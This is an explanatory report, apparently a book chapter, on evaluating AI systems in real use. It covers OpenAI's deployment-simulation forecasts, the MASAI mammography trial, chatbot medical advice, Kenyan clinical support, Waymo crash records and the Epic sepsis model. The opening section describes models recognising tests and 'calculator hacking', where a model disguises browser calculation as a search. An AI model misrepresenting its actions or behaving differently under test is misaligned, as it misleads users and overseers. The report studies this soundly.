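The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Mentions of being tested were also about as common in the models' written reasoning during simulated conversations as during real ones.

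The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. Thirteen rates changed by at least half and could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

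A tougher comparison is with the assumption that rates of misbehaviour will not change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this assumption. The results did not support the hypothesis, as the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by at least half. These cases matter most for a decision to release, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

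The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as the web tools. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method did better at discovering new kinds of misaligned behaviour. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that it would have found calculator hacking, the only new kind OpenAI identified in the conversations it studied, before release.

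Realistic test software is harder to provide for agents, which may read files and run programs hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI used another language model to simulate the responses of these tools. At first, a model classifying runs as real or simulated rarely mistook simulated runs for real ones. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the project's files and records of earlier tool responses, simulated runs passed as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

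Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because its conversations are private, so OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI also notes that a sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies, as the 3/n rule implies.

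That rule also sets the method's main limit. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. Rostamzadeh and colleagues' objection that average scores can hide rare but severe errors applies here too.

The sample also comes from people who were using the old model. If a new model can do more, people will ask it for different things, and a sample of past conversations can't include those requests. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so its rates may not apply to those uses. Some of the grading relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

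Sampling from real usage therefore reduces evaluation awareness, and may nearly eliminate it for common behaviour in ordinary chats. It helps much less with rare and dangerous situations. A developer who wants to know whether a model would help attack a power grid can't wait for enough examples to appear in the records. Someone has to construct the situation, and the model may recognise it as a test.

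## Trials in real use

A test set can score a system's answers, but it can't measure how people use the system. A radiologist may overrule a correct flag, and a patient may leave out the most important symptom. A randomised trial measures the combined effect of the system and the people using it. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with the system or to the usual care, then compare what happens to the two groups.

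Let Y₁ be what would happen to a patient if the clinic used the system, and Y₀ what would happen if it did not. Nobody can observe both for the same patient. But if chance alone forms the groups, the difference between their averages estimates

E[Y₁] − E[Y₀],

the average effect of using the system, including the way staff respond to it. If a hospital instead compared this year's patients with last year's, the difference would also include everything else that had changed in the meantime.

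Trials usually compare patients by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the software broke down for some of them. This keeps the groups comparable and counts breakdowns as part of the effect of installing the system in a hospital.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could do much of the second radiologist's work. At four sites, 106,106 women came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 declined to take part. The trial therefore included almost everyone who came for screening, whereas many retrospective reader studies use selected cases.

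Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. After each examination, the hospital's image archive assigned it at random to one of the two groups. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the program's marks around suspicious areas. They were also told to recall for further tests any woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the program had obviously raised a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the program.

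The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read, which kept the better radiologists from concentrating on one group's images.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
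| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers does not always help, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. This measure also avoids the problem of the clinic that biopsied only the people its physicians had flagged, because the researchers followed up all the women and so learned of cancers in those whom the radiologists had sent home.

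*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20. The trial narrowly met this requirement. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and two more in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21.

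The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening does not raise interval cancers by more than a fifth. It does not show that interval cancers fell, because the confidence interval includes 1. Even so, Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) says that AI-assisted screening achieved a 12% reduction, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported "significant decreases". An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly called the reduction non-significant.

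The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found: 338/(338 + 82) in the AI group and 262/(262 + 93) in the control group. Two randomised groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 or so could be cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, cancers that would never have caused harm, or the result of chance.

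The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Results from later screening rounds would help distinguish between the explanations. The trial has not measured whether fewer women die.

A test of Transpara alone could not have predicted these results, because the radiologists often overruled it. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the very highest scores. Recalling the rest would have sent about 400 more women for further tests, increasing recalls by more than a third. How radiologists use the program probably matters too. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which using AI to help read mammograms increased cancer detection by only 4–5%. They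 suggest that the difference may come from the software or from showing radiologists the risk scores while they read.

The radiologists may also have improved with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The last quarter of the trial must therefore have had roughly 94 cancers in the AI group and 58 in the control group, a much larger difference. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the program and come to trust it more, but with so few cancers, the difference could also be due to chance.

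At the start of 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, as AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* noted. It tested one program with one make of machine, in a country that recalls few women. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and the researchers had no data on ethnicity. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate, and MASAI did not compare its procedure with a single reading.

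Even a Swedish hospital that buys Transpara today may not get the version that the trial tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the old one, but did no better on interval cancers. It is probably at least as good, though the test was retrospective. The trial's main result was published more than three years after the last woman was screened, partly because interval cancers take two years to appear, and most software companies release new versions sooner than that.

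### Members of the public with a chatbot

People who use a chatbot for medical advice have no radiologist to overrule it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they manage. In the autumn of 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each participant listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

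Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users named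 a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

The transcripts help to explain how 95% became less than 35%. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, and users often failed to repeat it in their final answers. Leaving aside users who thought of the condition themselves,

share of right answers = share of conversations that mention it × share of those users who keep it,

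or about 0.69 × 0.5 ≈ 0.34.

The first loss arose partly because users left out information the models needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message lacked necessary information, and users supplied more of it later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

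The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they did little better than they would have done by picking from the suggestions at random.

The models' solo score was therefore fair, but for a different task from the one a chatbot faces in use. Doctors had written the scenarios and included the relevant facts, whereas a chatbot in use gets whatever a layperson thinks to type. With a test set of real users' messages, like the conversations OpenAI samples, the score would reflect the first loss but not the second, which happens after the model has answered.

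Two tests without human participants also failed to predict the result. The researchers scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a subject where its users scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Across the scenarios, their scores did not correlate with people's scores for naming conditions, and correlated only weakly for choosing what to do.

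The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone who is really ill may describe the symptoms more carefully, or may be too frightened to. The models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. A model that asked better questions might reduce the first loss, and one that gave a single clear recommendation might reduce the second. Applying the figures to today's chatbots would require a new trial, but the experiment does show that a model's score when tested alone guarantees little about how well people will do with its help.

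### Clinical officers in Kenya

GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the British participants, improved decisions in a Kenyan trial. The model powered AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes in the background, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. If the tool finds a problem with a diagnosis or treatment, it shows a yellow or red warning, and the clinician decides what to do.

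*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same group of clinics, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The clinics had to fit the tool to their way of working and encourage staff to use it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* gives the results of the randomised trial that followed. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Randomising clinicians instead of patients makes sense because a clinician who learned something from a warning would also use it on the next patient. Epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which clinicians had the tool found that it led to fuller notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans.

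The tool did not measurably benefit patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the tool harmed anyone.

These findings are compatible, since many patients in primary care recover whether or not the treatment plan is ideal. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose the tool prevented 16% of treatment failures, reducing the rate from 2.0% to 1.68%. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting this would need about 28,000 patients in each group, six times as many as this one had. It would need even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

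The contrast with the British experiment suggests that much depends on who uses a model and how. In Kenya, GPT-4o read notes by a trained clinician who had examined the patient and could judge the model's warnings. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

### Testing the person and the system together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers should focus much more on how well people perform with AI, instead of comparing machines with people. Part of their argument is that benchmarks that reward systems for outperforming people encourage developers to replace people. This social argument is a reason to build different systems, and someone could reject it and still accept the argument about measurement.

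That argument starts from the point of the screening example, where the separate scores of the physicians and the system did not determine their joint result. If a person working alone is right in a share h of cases, their accuracy with the system is

h + g − l,

where g is the share of cases in which the advice turns a wrong decision into a right one, and l the share in which it does the opposite. The system's own accuracy limits g and l but does not determine them. In an invented example with 100 cases, a weak system helps and a strong one does slight harm:

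| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone is right | 80 | 80 |
| System alone is right | 70 | 90 |
| Only the system is right | 10 | 15 |
| ...and the person accepts its advice | 6 | 3 |
| Only the person is right | 20 | 5 |
| ...but the person follows the system | 2 | 4 |
| Person with the system is right | 80 + 6 − 2 = 84 | 80 + 3 − 4 = 79 |

Kulveit and colleagues cite an experimental study by Bansal and others (2021), which found that making a system more accurate can make the team of person and system perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong. This could happen if the weaker system made blunders that anyone could spot, while the stronger one's rare errors looked as convincing as its correct answers.

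When a person makes the final decision, it is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for the system alone to match people. Even a team that does at least as well as the person alone may do worse than the system would by itself. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. If a hospital removed the radiologist in response, nobody would be there to catch the system's errors, and the system would have to perform as well in use as it did when tested alone.

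When a system decides alone, its performance matters most. Kulveit and colleagues accept that self-driving cars need thorough testing by themselves, though they add that remote operators and other drivers are also involved. MASAI is an intermediate case, because the program decided whether a second radiologist would look at a mammogram but never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her images.

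The main objection to testing people and systems together is that it takes too long. Developers can run a benchmark overnight, while recruiting participants takes months. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest quick tests of the system alone for every version, simulated users while developers are improving the design, and real participants when the system is close to release. They would not let simulations replace the final test with people. Simulated users can also mislead developers during design, since a developer who relied on the results with simulated patients could easily have chosen the wrong design.

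### How many cleared devices have had a trial

Trials of this kind are rare for medical AI products on the American market. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and searched for trials of each. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

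The FDA does not always ask for such evidence. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, quote a report from a summit held by the American Medical Association's journal, which says that clearance does not necessarily require a device to improve clinical outcomes. They also cite a study of recalled AI devices, which found that most of those from publicly traded companies had not been clinically tested. However, if most devices are never clinically tested, most recalled devices will be untested even if testing makes no difference. To show that testing matters, the study would need to compare recall rates for tested and untested devices.

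A reasonable reply to Lunde's count is that many devices may not need a trial. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber can be checked against careful manual measurements, and a trial large enough to detect the software's effect on deaths would cost far more than it was worth. Tobey and colleagues likewise think the need for evidence grows with the risk. The FDA already chooses not to enforce its device rules for some low-risk mental health software, such as reminders and symptom trackers.

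This reply probably applies to a good part of the 1,357 devices, but finding out how much would require sorting them by what they do and how much harm an error would cause. Products the FDA does not review would not normally appear in a list of cleared devices, so they cannot explain the low count. Risk can also be hard to judge in advance. Tobey and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as an example of limited risk, and people then began using them as therapists.

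Lunde searched the American trial register and PubMed, a database of medical papers, so the count could miss trials that did not name the product or were registered elsewhere, as the Kenyan trial was in a Pan-African register. Several clearances may also cover successive versions of one product, so a single trial could be relevant to more than one of them. The true number of trials could be well above 34, though it would have to be many times higher before trials became the norm. A device without a prospective trial may still have a good retrospective reader study behind it.

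## Records of systems in use

Since few systems go through a trial, most evidence about how they work in practice comes from records kept after release. These records can cover far more cases than a trial, including rare ones. But nobody assigns the cases at random, so the system and the people may have handled different kinds of cases, and a comparison has to correct for that.

### Waymo's crash record

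The largest record of this kind with a human benchmark comes from Waymo's taxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

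Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, where the taxis had driven few miles. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is comparable to the second figure, because usually only one vehicle in a crash belongs to the fleet. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

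The next step corrects for injuries that the police never hear about. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes, so the correction multiplies the recorded rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Waymo, by contrast, must report every alleged injury. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit these cities, but even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

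Finally, the researchers weight each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, just as a tester reweights an unrepresentative test set. They do this because taxis go where their passengers are. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how one fleet in San Francisco moved into denser districts after its commercial launch, and its benchmark then rose to more than 30% above the county average. Human drivers also crash more often late at night, but the researchers cannot make a similar correction for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

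The result also depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. Its share of expected crashes is higher because the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%.

### Why rear-end crashes fell least

The reduction varies greatly between types of crash:

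| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (after another crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |

An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also found a 96% reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles. None of the 11 crash types it studied was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

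Almost half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear, mostly because other drivers run into its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. A car has much less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front, which it can avoid by keeping its distance.

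Some of these crashes may still be partly Waymo's fault. The review found a few cases in which the car may have braked for something that was not there, and one in which it had stopped in a no-stopping zone. The reviewer relied on Waymo's own accounts, which may leave out some of the car's mistakes.

The crash rate also leaves out crashes that a stopped Waymo causes without being hit. In October 2025 a routing mistake took a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. No vehicle touched the Waymo, so the crash falls outside Waymo's comparison, which counts only crashes in which its vehicle hit something or was hit. The rule is fair, because police records also leave out human drivers whose cars were not touched. But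 a fleet that often stopped in dangerous places could cause many crashes that never appeared in its rate.

Many vehicles in a fleet can fail together, which an average failure rate does not show. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. In April 2026, taxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

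### What outside researchers accept and dispute

Until recently, most analyses of Waymo's record came from the company or its partners. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, as saying he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data.

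Six months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, released its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To avoid estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported, the researchers read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about their driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736 crashes.

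By this method, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. This difference supports the explanation for the rear-end figures.

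The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in all police-reportable crashes. Their figures for human drivers cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. If the city is harder to drive in, as Waymo's weighted benchmark implies, the wider comparison understates Waymo's advantage. Both methods show a large reduction overall, but the estimated size depends on where the human drivers were driving.

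The study is a preprint that relies on mileage Waymo published voluntarily. No other American company has released enough data for such a comparison, so the record is evidence about Waymo, not driverless cars in general.

Another dispute concerns empty cars. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University points out that around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so there is often nobody inside to be hurt. In the insurers' study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. An injury occurred, or could not be ruled out, in 6 of those 31 crashes (19%) and in 15 of the other 33 (45%). If the 45% rate had applied to all 64, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21.

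Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion would bring it to about 0.93 per million miles, still 75% below the benchmark. This rough estimate, based on few crashes, suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference. Waymo also notes that its airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car, and the rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82% lower.

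Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that nobody outside Waymo knows how much its cars depend on the remote staff who advise them in difficult situations. Waymo answers that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash rate of the cars and staff together is the relevant one for a passenger, but it would be a poor guide to the crash rate of a service with fewer staff per car.

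### Average drivers and careful ones

Waymo compares its software with the average driver because, it says, it wants to measure the effect on the status quo. The substitution argument depends on that comparison, but the British standard requires one with careful and competent drivers. Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, but only in particular situations. Calculating a crash rate for such drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive in that state, which nobody records.

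Goodall estimates that a model driver crashes a third less often than average, which allows a rough comparison with Waymo. Reducing the average-driver benchmark by a third gives about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 73% below that. Goodall's estimate comes from other roads and includes minor bumps, so it cannot establish the exact difference, but Waymo's injury rate is low enough that it would probably still be below a stricter benchmark. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's results only as evidence that current vehicles do better than the average driver, and warns that they may not apply to other companies or to Britain.

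A robotaxi might also replace a professional driver. Miller (2026) disputes an Impact NYC report that claimed Waymos have fewer injury crashes than New York's existing for-hire vehicles but significantly more serious ones. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

### Deaths, after 271 million miles

Waymo's mileage is now very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to test the death rate. But their figure applies only if nobody dies during the test, and two fatal crashes are on record.

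The first of the two fatal crashes happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when an SUV hit the waiting vehicles at high speed, killing one person. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account, in which the car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle struck it from behind. The motorcyclist fell into the road, another car hit him, and he died in hospital.

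Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault, but both have to count because the human death rate also includes people killed by somebody else's mistake. The calculation leaves out a fatal crash in Dallas because it happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas whose miles make up the total. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported on 11 August that an SUV had thrown a pedestrian into a Waymo's path in that crash.

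There may have been one further death by June that these accounts do not mention. It is unlikely that there were more, since Waymo counts only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death. The same formula as before then gives these bounds:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 (on record) | 0.74 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

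Kalra and Paddock used an American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and Scanlon and colleagues give a rate of 1.20 for 2024. Because Waymo's record includes only two deaths, its true rate could be anywhere from well below the national rate to almost twice as high. The fleet would have to reach a total of about 580 million miles without another death to bring the top of that range down to 1.09.

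A national death rate counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved, so it is not quite the right comparison. In the insurers' study, human drivers on surface streets in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes by June. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but just short of the usual standard. Even this comparison may overstate Waymo's safety, because fast roads are deadlier and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

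Small counts make such comparisons unstable. In January 2026 Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had then reported by its two fatal crashes. He got one per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. By June the same calculation gave one per 136 million, better than the average. Koopman expects a clear answer at around two billion miles.

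The reduction in serious injuries cannot settle the matter either. If both fatal crashes are among the three serious ones, two-thirds of the fleet's serious crashes killed someone, whereas in ordinary traffic serious injuries far outnumber deaths. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo's ratio of deaths to serious injuries is different, but they don't support assuming it is the same.

Kalra and Paddock's figure also applies only to a system that does not change, and Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. This would be practical for measuring injuries. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it covers 5 million in a little over a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo, at its current rate, 3 or 4, which is enough to show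 a large difference. But if the count were reset after each major update, no version would drive far enough to show a difference in deaths.

### The Epic sepsis model

Waymo's results in use broadly support its claims about injuries, but a widely used hospital alarm performed much worse on data other than its developer's. The alarm, a model offered by the American medical-records software company Epic, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

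Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

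| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have the condition. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics on time. Doctors had already acted in the other cases, so an alert would probably have added little.

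Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A different threshold could have caught more patients, but with more false alarms. It could not have raised the area under the curve above 0.63, because that measure does not depend on the threshold.

Part of the gap comes from how Wong and colleagues scored the model. The 0.63 figure counts each hospital stay as one case. When they instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the area under the curve was between 0.72 and 0.76, close to the bottom of Epic's range. A hospital comparing the two sets of figures would need to know what each one measured.

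The timing of a prediction matters too. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested Epic's model on about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than chance, using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Patient records reflect doctors' own suspicions, for example through the tests they order. A model can score well by detecting those suspicions, but its predictions then give doctors little new information.

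The model's performance also depended on who was in hospital. A study of 24 American hospitals found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

In 2022 Epic revised its sepsis model, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before use. Local training addresses the difference between populations, but it gives every hospital a different model. The Michigan figures do not measure how well these models work, so each hospital needs to test its own, using scores produced before treatment begins.

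### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also remain accurate but fail to help people. Google developed a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. In tests on stored images, it was about as accurate as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations of nurses using it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

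The system rejected photographs that were too dark or blurred. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken, and in the first six months the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and time off work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections caused further delays, since the clinics had to upload every image.

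Accuracy on usable images leaves out the patients whose photographs the system rejects. Suppose the system rejects 21% of sick people's photographs and finds 90% of the sick people whose photographs it accepts. It then finds only 0.79 × 90% ≈ 71% of all the sick people on the day. Finding those whose photographs it rejected depends on whether they go to their appointments. A test set of raw photographs from these clinics would have included the rejected images, but somebody would still have had to observe the clinics to learn about the travel and the nurses' response.

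Google changed the procedure so that specialists would review rejected images before patients were sent elsewhere. In a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists detected 84.8%, with almost the same specificity. The fault observed earlier was in how the clinics could use the system, and it would have been a poor reason to doubt the system's accuracy.

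### Waymo and stopped school buses

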